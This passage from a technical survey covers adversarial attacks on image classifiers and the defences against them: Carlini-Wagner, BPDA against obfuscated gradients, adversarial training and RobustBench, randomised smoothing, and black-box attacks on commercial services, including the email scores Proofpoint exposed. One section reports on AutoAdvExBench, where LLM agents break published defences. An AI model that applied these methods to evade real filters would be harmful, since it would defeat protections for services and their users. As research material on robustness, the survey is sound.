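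Using scores instead of probabilities helps the attack even against a network with no defence. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties on 1,000 digits, including the same margin computed from scores and from probabilities. When the target was the hardest class for each digit, the margin computed from scores always succeeded, while the one computed from probabilities succeeded between 18% and 53% of the time, depending on how the search kept pixels within their limits. Some probability-based penalties have a tiny slope near the original picture and a much steeper one near the boundary, so no single value of c suits the whole search.

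The altered picture must also be valid. A search that simply clips each pixel to the range from 0 to 1 can get stuck, because a pixel pushed past the limit has a slope of zero. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel as

x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays between 0 and 1 whatever w is, and the search can adjust w freely.

If the constant c is too small, the penalty for changing the picture outweighs the gain, and the search stays where it started. If c is too large, the search crosses the boundary with a larger perturbation than necessary. The attack therefore runs 20 rounds of binary search for the smallest c that works, with 10,000 gradient steps in each round. It then rounds every pixel to a whole brightness level and, if rounding weakens the result, adjusts pixels one at a time to repair it.

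Two variants handle the other norms. For L0, the attack finds a perturbation, then resets the pixel that contributes least and freezes it at its original value. It repeats this until it can no longer find a perturbation that works. For L∞, the attack penalises only changes above a limit, and lowers that limit by 10% after each success.

All three versions succeeded on every picture, with or without distillation. The table gives the average size of the perturbation for a randomly chosen target class, with distillation at a temperature of 100.

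| | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed (L0) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change (L∞) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Distillation did have some effect on CIFAR-10, where the L2 distance nearly doubled to 0.60. But over 3,072 values, that is about 3 brightness levels per value, which is still very hard to see. The average L∞ change is also below the usual budget of 8/255.

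The parameter κ is useful against a network whose gradients the attacker cannot use. With κ at 20, the search continues until the target class scores 20 points above every other class, so the network misclassifies the input with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner built such examples on an ordinary digit classifier. Nearly all of them transferred to a second ordinary network once κ reached about 20, and all of them transferred to a distilled network when κ was 40. An attacker could therefore defeat distillation without computing a distilled network's gradient.

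### Cleaning the picture first

Hiding the gradient without removing the adversarial examples was a common mistake. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence's creators claimed, without a mathematical proof, that it would withstand a white-box attacker. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for a design that leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and the claims about them held up.

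A gradient can become useless in three ways. It is "shattered" if some step, such as rounding, has no slope or a misleading one. It is "stochastic" if the defence makes random choices each time it runs, so that a gradient computed for one run is wrong for the next. And it can vanish or explode if the defence passes the picture through a very long chain of calculations.

Several of the seven defences altered the picture before classifying it, to try to destroy the perturbation. This is appealing because it needs no knowledge of the attack, and some versions work with an existing model. One group had tested five such methods on ImageNet photographs: cropping and rescaling, storing colours with fewer bits, JPEG compression, deleting random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly, and rebuilding the picture from small patches of clean pictures. The best method kept accuracy above 60% under the strongest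 attack the group tried.

JPEG compression rounds values off, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and the chain rule then gives a gradient of zero for the whole system. Athalye and colleagues got round this with an approximation. If g is the cleaning step and f the classifier, then g(x) is close to x, because cleaning is supposed to leave a picture looking the same. The slope of g is therefore roughly 1, and

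∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The attacker cleans the current picture, runs the classifier on the result, and computes the gradient there, then applies that gradient to the uncleaned picture as if no cleaning had happened. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. This technique is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

Against random cropping or patching, the attacker uses expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws and so favours a perturbation that works for most of them. Where a method was both random and impossible to differentiate, Athalye and colleagues combined the two techniques. They reduced the accuracy of a model protected by the strongest of the five methods to 0%, at the smallest perturbation limit its designers had considered, and the model put every picture in the wrong class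 that the attackers had chosen.

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five input transformations (ImageNet) | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the picture | over 60% for the best | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Changes the picture's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Replaces each value with a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
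| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Moves the picture towards one that a generative model finds more probable | 46% | 9% |

Averaging made it practical to attack random resizing over many random choices, which its designers had dismissed as computationally impossible. Thermometer encoding, which turns a value of 0.66 into 1111110000, was meant to stop the network from responding linearly to its input. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80%. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the figure for adversarial training alone.

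Defense-GAN, the partly broken defence, cleans an image of a digit by replacing it with the nearest picture that a generative model can produce. Even a perfect version of this cleaning would miss some adversarial examples, because Athalye and colleagues found some among the generative model's own pictures, which it would leave unchanged. The real defence finds the nearest picture only approximately, so it can alter these examples. The group therefore built a second attack, using BPDA, that succeeded only 45% of the time.

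An attacker needs to know what the cleaning step is. Athalye and colleagues note that the patching method may be stronger against someone who doesn't know exactly how it works. But a marketplace that compresses and resizes every upload in a standard way can't count on keeping its method secret.

They also list signs that a model seems robust only because the attack used to test it is flawed. A single-step attack should never beat one with many steps, and random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, because it can replace the whole picture. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had shown a sign of this kind. Examples transferred from another model lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

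### Thirteen more defences

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost no new defences had faced such a test in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defences from the main machine-learning conferences and broke them all, although most had already been tested against adaptive attacks.

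k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defences, was designed to hide the model's gradients. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which values are kept, so the loss jumps and its gradient is valid only over tiny distances. The designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy when they combined the defence with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the picture at each step of their attack, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives far higher robust accuracy, so adding the defence made the model weaker.

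ME-Net, another picture-cleaning method, deletes many pixels at random and reconstructs the picture from the rest. Its designers attacked it with BPDA but did not average over the random deletions, and their attack left accuracy at 35%. Averaging over 40 random choices at each step reduced accuracy to 15%. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the cleaning step and attacked the classifier alone, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged pictures had apparently made the classifier itself a little more robust, and the cleaning added almost nothing.

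A third defence mixes each picture with several others and averages the results. Its designers tested it with an adaptive attack that attacked the model many times and averaged the resulting perturbations, most of which had failed. Accuracy under that attack was about 57%. Averaging the gradients within a single attack instead reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defence.

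Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. The designers had often tested their defences with attacks that broke earlier ones, without adapting them. Tramèr's team contacted all the designers, and everyone who replied accepted the results. No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, so the team concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and need careful work for each defence.

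### Handing the job to AI agents

Five years later, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do this work by themselves. In the task, as described in an earlier version of the paper (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent may receive the paper that proposed a defence, its source code, a working version of the defended model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures. It must return 1,000 altered pictures within the budget, using any method. The defence counts as broken if the model's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

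The benchmark has two sets of defences. One contains 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, whose creators rewrote published defences to be as simple as possible. The other contains 51 implementations from real research projects, which are often messy and badly documented. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences by itself. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences.

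In the earlier version, the best agent on real code, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form, computed gradients for 22, carried out a working single-step attack on 13 and broke 11. Much of the difficulty came from ordinary software problems. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. But when a defence obfuscated its gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Tramèr and colleagues considered finding that fix impossible to automate.

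These agents are old by the standards of late 2026, so 37% is probably a minimum for what current ones could do. The attempts were also cheap, and in the earlier version they cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. A defence that is safe only because nobody has bothered to design an attack for it is therefore likely to become less safe as agents improve.

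## Adversarial training, from the 2017 experiment to the 2026 record

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples while a network is learning and trains the network to classify them correctly. The two ICLR 2018 defences that withstood Athalye and colleagues' attacks both used a form of it, and the most robust networks still do. On CIFAR-10, at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, the best robust accuracy has risen from about 45% in 2017 to nearly 74%. These networks take far more computation to train than ordinary ones and usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. Their robustness also drops quickly when perturbations are larger than those used in training or of a different kind.

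### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the average loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out to lower the average of the worst losses an attacker could cause:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss L that any perturbation δ within the budget can produce on a picture x with the correct label y. E averages this loss over all pictures, and training adjusts the weights θ to make the average as small as possible. If the average came close to zero, almost no allowed perturbation could fool the network, whichever attack produced it.

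For the three-pixel cat classifier, the inner problem has an exact answer. The attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, so g falls by (4 + 3 + 2)ε, or 9ε. Training on this worst case penalizes the size of each weight, so a weight stays large only if its pixel carries more evidence than the attacker can cancel. Deep networks have no such formula. Their loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and the attacker has to search for a high one.

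Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the search:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Each round takes a fast gradient sign step of size α from the current picture xₜ. The projection Π then moves any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, the budget is 8 levels and the step is 2. The attack first picks a random point within the budget, say 105. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts to 108. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

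The random start lets an attacker run the search several times and keep the best result. To test the effect of the starting point, the group ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The resulting perturbations were far apart and nearly perpendicular to each other, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. The group conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD finds, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand other gradient attacks. They accepted that a few isolated perturbations with much higher loss might still exist.

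Each training step attacks the current network on a batch of pictures, then updates the weights using the altered pictures with their true labels. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient at the worst-case picture is also the correct gradient for lowering the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds the worst case only approximately, but in the experiments the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily.

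Each attack step in the loop needs its own gradient calculation, so seven steps and one weight update take about eight times as much computation as an ordinary update.

### What the 2017 networks could withstand

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2 levels and a budget of 8 levels. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3, nearly a third of the brightness range. The table gives the accuracy of the trained networks.

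| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the same number of steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest PGD attack transferred from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

Adversarial training was a great success on MNIST digits compared with ordinary training, which produced a network with 99.2% accuracy on clean images but only 6.4% under the single-step attack. The researchers called their CIFAR-10 result significant but far from satisfactory. They still concluded that secure networks were within reach, and invited others to attack theirs.

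Training with a weaker attack did not work at these budgets. A network trained on single-step examples learned to handle only the narrow set of perturbations that the fast gradient sign method produces, and had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD also failed, assigning every picture to the same class, although they learned the task well from unaltered pictures. A boundary that keeps a whole box of altered pictures on the right side has to be more complicated than one that only separates the originals, so the group made its CIFAR-10 network ten times as wide.

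### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

PGD became the usual test of a defence, but researchers could easily run it badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this partly to the fixed step size, which each researcher had to choose, and partly to the usual loss. The gradient of that loss vanishes when a network gives its predicted class a probability near 1, as happens after defensive distillation. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 79.67% accuracy against an attack using that loss, but only 41.16% when the attack used a better one.

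The better loss divides the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

−(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 12, 8 and 4, with the correct class on top, this is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so inflated scores no longer hide the gradient. Croce and Hein start with steps of 2ε and check progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, the attack halves the step size and resumes from the best picture so far.

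Their package, AutoAttack, runs this improved PGD twice, once with the usual loss and once with a targeted form of the new loss. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth is a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. The attacks need no tuning, so a defence's designers can't make it look stronger by choosing poor settings.

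Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 points. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Mądry and colleagues' public CIFAR-10 network fell only three points, to 44.04%, and several later defences that had been presented as the best scored lower than that.

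AutoAttack is a minimum test, as Croce and Hein said themselves. It lowered the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All from 52.4% to 18.5%, while Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack lowered it to 0.16%.

In 2020 Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues started *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Because a standard attack is unreliable against unusual designs, they generally accept only models that have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not run an optimisation while classifying. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and list the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced for a model as its "best known" figure.

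### Who holds the record

Which model ranks first on CIFAR-10 depends on which of those two figures is used. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks models by AutoAttack alone, and the model it ranks as most robust has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. That model is an earlier network with an add-on called MeanSparse, which removes small variations in the network's internal values around their averages. An adapted attack that combined the improved PGD with BPDA, the technique used against JPEG compression, lowered the model's robust accuracy to 73.10%.

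RobustBench therefore ranks the earlier network first, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues published that network in 2024. It does slightly better without MeanSparse, so the add-on's apparent gain of one and a half percentage points probably came from hiding the gradient from the attack.

MeanSparse had similar results on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, RobustBench reports that its robust accuracy drops from 44.78% to 42.25% under the adapted attack, slightly less than the 42.66% the network scores without MeanSparse. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, Bunzel lists MeanSparse first at 62.12%, but Croce and colleagues list it third at 58.92%. The top network in their table, by Xu and colleagues, has 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy. An ordinary ImageNet network in the same table has 76.52% clean accuracy and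 0% robust accuracy.

A newer add-on may have beaten the CIFAR-10 record. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaces the last layer of a robust network with a rule that assigns each picture to the class whose typical internal values are closest to the picture's own. Those typical values come partly from training data and partly from the batch of pictures being classified. In Wang's tests, this change raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered its clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%.

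The new layer depends on which label the old classifier chooses. That choice has no gradient, so Wang did not rely on the system's own gradients. Wang instead tested it with adversarial examples made for the old classifier and for a smoothed version of the new one, and with a gradient-free attack on the real system. This was a serious attempt at an adaptive attack. But MeanSparse also looked like an improvement until an attack accounted for its missing gradient, and most of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already passed their designers' adaptive tests. Until other people have tried to break Wang's system, 73.71% is the safer figure to call the record.

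Much of the progress since 2017 came from more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures. A 2019 network that also learned from unlabelled photographs has a robust accuracy of 59.53% in Croce and colleagues' table, and one trained on AI-generated pictures reached 66.10% in 2021. Better generators raised this to 70.69% in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated pictures, 6,000 times as many as in the original collection, and gained about three more points. According to Bunzel, the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the record is two years old.

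### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report a network's clean accuracy without giving that of an ordinary network. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, subtracting the clean accuracy of several ordinary networks from that of each robust one. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, from the best ordinary network on record and, where Bunzel could find one, from an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

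| Data and budget | Robust models | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary network | Gap to the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | −7.71 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | −29.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The comparison with the best network exaggerates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary networks are often larger or newer. The last column is a fairer comparison, though Bunzel found exact matches for fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models. For ImageNet, he took the ordinary networks' accuracies from an older training recipe although a better one exists, so the real gap may be larger.

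For the online marketplace that screens sellers' photographs, a gap of 8.5 points would mean 850 more mistakes in every 10,000 honest uploads. Few businesses would accept that to stop an occasional attack. The gap is smaller for the best recent networks. Bartoldson and colleagues' network has a clean accuracy only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on the same leaderboard, though still almost 6 points below that of the best ordinary network. It also needed 300 million extra pictures, which might have improved an ordinary network too.

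### Outside the trained budget

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness to perturbations larger than those used in training. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network fell sharply soon after the maximum change per pixel passed 0.3 of the brightness range, the limit used in training. No training could raise the limit beyond 0.5, because an attacker who can change every pixel by half the brightness range can turn any image into the same uniform grey.

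In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) measured the drop on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. He trained one small network in three ways and attacked each version with 20 steps of PGD from three random starts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
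| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Doubling the attacker's budget cut the second network's accuracy from 73% to 8%. The third network was more accurate at both budgets and lost only another 1.6 points of clean accuracy, so in this case it made sense to train for a stronger attacker than expected.

Durgule also recorded how the loss rose during each attack, since some researchers treat a smooth, slow rise as a sign of robustness. At a budget of 0.1, the curves of the two adversarially trained networks were nearly the same, with final average losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but the networks' accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differed by 60 points. He concluded that such curves can't replace measuring accuracy. His evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because at 0.1, where he recorded the curves, the accuracies also differed by only about 2 points. The comparison does show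 that attacking a network at one budget may reveal very little about its accuracy at another.

Robustness to an attacker doesn't carry over to every natural disturbance either. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog added. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, and three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an especially bad case, but adversarial training helps on average across all the common kinds of damage in that test collection.

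### Pictures on which robust networks and people disagree

If a robust network had learned to see categories as people do, it should also agree with them about unusual images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator and a gradient-free search to make 1,008 images on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might label an image "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgements per image.

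Each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, about as often as chance. The majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so people were not just guessing.

The average of 50% follows from the design, though. Whenever a person picks one of the two labels, exactly one of the two classifiers agrees, so the four networks had to average 50%. The informative result is how close each network's score was to 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated one of the four judging pictures like a person, it scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, far above any of the real networks.

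Seventeen other robust networks are a better guide to the size of the problem because they weren't used to make the pictures. On average they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy were no closer to people. The experiment included no ordinary networks, so it can't be used to tell whether adversarial training had brought the robust networks any closer. In earlier work with smaller pictures, people tended to side with a robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

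This is consistent with the leaderboard, because adversarial training trains a network to give the same answer throughout a small box around each training picture, and the generated pictures did not have to lie in any such box.

### From measured to proved robustness

Every robust accuracy given so far is an upper bound on the true one, while a proof gives a lower bound. The proof for the three-pixel classifier is short. The attacker can lower g by at most 9ε, and g starts at 0.1, so no change of up to 2 levels per pixel can turn the cat into a dog. For a deep network, a verifier can similarly compute the range of possible values layer by layer. These ranges grow wider than the true ones because the worst cases for different values may not be able to occur together. A verifier may therefore fail to prove that a network is safe on a picture even when it is.

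A network trained with such a proof in mind can keep the ranges tight. The most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests was one of these. AutoAttack left its accuracy at 93.96% for a budget of 0.3, and the network's designers had proved that it could not fall below 93.32%. The true figure lies between the two, so only 64 of the 10,000 test pictures are in doubt. However, Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defences could not yet compete with the measured robustness of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with larger perturbations.

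Randomised smoothing gives a proof without examining the network's layers at all. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be a lower bound on how often the winning label comes up, and pB an upper bound for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no perturbation with an L2 size below

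R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the winning label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof works because moving the original picture a short way only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The winning label's share of the copies therefore can't drop suddenly, whatever the shape of the network's boundary. It falls fastest if the boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the move. In that case, a move of 0.64, which is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, lowers the winner's share from 90% to 50% and raises the runner-up's from 10% to 50%, so any shorter move leaves the winner ahead.

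Each classification with this guarantee may take thousands of runs of the network, and because the defender estimates pA from a sample, there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. The network also has to recognise pictures through very strong noise, since σ = 0.5 typically changes each pixel by half the brightness range.

An L2 radius also becomes much smaller when converted to the L∞ budgets on the leaderboard. On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.64 covers every perturbation of up to about 3 levels per value. On a 224 by 224 colour image, it covers less than half a level, which is below the smallest change an 8-bit file can store.

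Covering the full 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10 requires a radius of 1.74. With the same noise, the winning label would have to come up at least 99.975% of the time. To establish that with 99.9% confidence, the defender would need about 27,000 noisy copies, all classified with that label. ImageNet's smaller budget of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1, which is twelve standard deviations of the noise, and no practical number of copies could establish a share that close to 100%.

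## Attacks on commercial services without access to the model

A seller who wants to get a banned item past a marketplace's classifier can't compute the model's gradients, because the weights are on the marketplace's servers. At most, the seller sees a label or a score for each upload. The seller can still build an adversarial example on a surrogate model and submit it to the service, or search for a perturbation by querying the service itself. Researchers have fooled commercial services both ways, and an example built on a surrogate can succeed with a single request.

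### Training a surrogate on the service's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, were the first to do this to a deep network on another company's servers. Their target was MetaMind, a service that trained classifiers on customers' data and returned only labels. The group uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and MetaMind trained a network with 94.97% accuracy without revealing its design. They then attacked it as an outsider would:

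1. Collect a small set of suitable pictures, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Send them to the service and record its labels.
3. Train a surrogate on the labelled pictures.
4. Make a new picture from each old one, using the surrogate's gradient.
5. Go back to step 2 with the enlarged set, and repeat for several rounds.

The formula for a new picture resembles the fast gradient sign method:

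x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_y(x))

Here F_y(x) is the surrogate's output for the label y that the service gave to x, and the step λ is 0.1. The new pictures lie in the directions where the surrogate's output changes fastest, so the service's labels for them show whether its output changes there too. When the group sent random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn.

The surrogate did not have to be very accurate for the attack to work. The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and doubled the set six times to get 6,400 pictures. The surrogate trained on these pictures classified only 67.00% of test digits correctly, but MetaMind misclassified 78.72% of the digits altered by applying the fast gradient sign method to it with ε at 0.3. A surrogate that started from 150 real MNIST digits reached 81.20% accuracy, and MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of its adversarial examples.

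The group repeated the attack on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using a linear surrogate and 800 labels for each. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

These figures are old and slightly overstate how well the attack works. A budget of 0.3 is large, and the services would have misclassified 5% to 8% of the digits without an attack. Amazon's model was linear, which helps explain its very high misclassification rate. All three companies had trained their models on data that the researchers supplied. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes this and describes an attack on Google Cloud Vision, a ready-made service that Google had trained on its own data.

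The surrogate need not have the same design as the target. Papernot and colleagues tried nine surrogate designs against their own digit classifier, with ε at 0.4. Between 43% and 76% of the examples transferred, and the best surrogate was the one that copied the target's design. They called the effect of the design limited. A 33-point range is not small, but even the worst surrogate fooled the target almost half the time. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports transfer between very different kinds of model, including deep networks, decision trees and classifiers that compare an input with its nearest stored examples.

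Attackers can also use a surrogate to get around defences that hide the gradient. Papernot's group tested this on defensive distillation, which he had helped to invent. The fast gradient sign method failed when they applied it directly to a distilled network. When they applied it to a surrogate trained on that network's labels, the resulting examples fooled the distilled network at every distillation temperature they tried, because the surrogate had ordinary gradients.

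A network trained on single-step adversarial examples at a budget of 0.15 gave results similar to those for thermometer encoding. At an attack budget of 0.3, a direct attack fooled it 10.12% of the time, and an attack through a surrogate fooled it 38.54% of the time. The attacker without the weights did better, which is a sign that the network's own gradients were misleading. Training at a budget of 0.3 cut the surrogate attack's success rate to 1.31%, though such training does not protect a network against PGD.

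### The scores in Proofpoint's email headers

A model is easier to copy when the service reveals its scores, because a score shows how close an input is to the threshold, while a label shows only which side it is on. Proofpoint, a company that filters email for businesses, revealed such scores by accident when its Email Protection product wrote them into the headers of messages it processed, where recipients could read them.

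In 2019 the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores, and trained a copy of the classifier on them. They could then run unlimited tests on the copy, on their own computer, to find out which words raised or lowered a message's score. An attacker could use this to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably. The public vulnerability database lists the problem as CVE-2019-20634.

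Proofpoint's case is unusual because the weakness is listed in the same catalogue as ordinary software bugs and can be partly fixed like one, by removing the scores before outsiders can see them. But an attacker may not need the scores, because the attack on MetaMind used only labels, and a spammer can always find out whether a test message arrived.

### Searching through the service itself

An attacker can also measure the gradient by querying the service, without a surrogate. Suppose the service runs the three-pixel cat classifier and returns the probability of "cat", which is 0.52498 for the original picture. The attacker sends three versions of the picture, each with a different pixel brightened by one level. The probability becomes 0.52889 for the first pixel, 0.52204 for the second and 0.52693 for the third. The changes are +0.00391, −0.00294 and +0.00195, almost exactly in the ratio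 of the classifier's weights, 4 : −3 : 2, so the attacker now knows which way to move every pixel.

ZOO, which Chen and colleagues published in 2017, applies this idea to neural networks. It measures each slope with two requests, one with the value slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered. A complete gradient for a 224 by 224 colour picture would take 301,056 requests, so ZOO updates only a few values at a time and can search for a coarse perturbation before refining it. Later attacks need far fewer requests because they change all the values at once in random directions and average the results to get a rough gradient.

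Square Attack (Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is the random search in AutoAttack and doesn't estimate a gradient. It picks a random square in the picture, moves the colours inside it up or down as far as the budget allows, and keeps the change if the score of the correct class falls relative to the other classes.

If the service returns only a label, small changes to a picture usually don't change the output. The attacker therefore starts with a picture that the service already labels differently from the original, which may be an unrelated photograph, and gradually makes it more like the original. Each step of the Boundary Attack (Brendel and colleagues, 2018) combines a random change that keeps the distance to the original about the same with a small move towards the original. The attacker keeps the result only if its label still differs from the original's.

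HopSkipJump, from 2020, uses requests more efficiently. The attacker first finds the decision boundary on the line between the two pictures by repeatedly testing the midpoint. Ten requests locate it to within about a thousandth of the starting distance. The attacker then sends small random variations of the picture found there. Some get the correct label and some the wrong one, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attacker takes a step in that direction, finds the boundary again, and repeats.

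The request counts for the two search methods below are rough orders of magnitude, since they depend on the picture, the budget and whether the attacker wants a particular wrong label.

| Route | What the service must return | Requests | Trace at the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on the service's labels | Labels | 800 to 6,400 in the 2016 tests, then one per adversarial example | A large batch of artificial pictures, many derived from the same few originals |
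| Existing surrogate, then transfer | Nothing in advance | One | One ordinary upload |
| Search with scores (ZOO, Square Attack) | Scores | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands per picture | A long series of nearly identical pictures |
| Search with labels (Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump) | The winning label | Thousands to hundreds of thousands per picture | A long series of similar pictures whose labels keep switching |

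Limiting requests per account makes searching slower and more expensive, although Papernot and colleagues point out that attackers can divide the requests among several accounts. Query monitoring checks for the series of similar pictures that a search produces. This doesn't work when the attacker has made the adversarial example using another model, because the first request contains the finished example and there are no earlier pictures to compare it with.

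### Models that describe pictures

People now often send pictures to vision-language models, such as recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, which take pictures and text and reply in text. Training a surrogate to imitate one would be enormously expensive. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) argues that only a handful of companies could do it for GPT-3, and that the culprit would be easy to trace.

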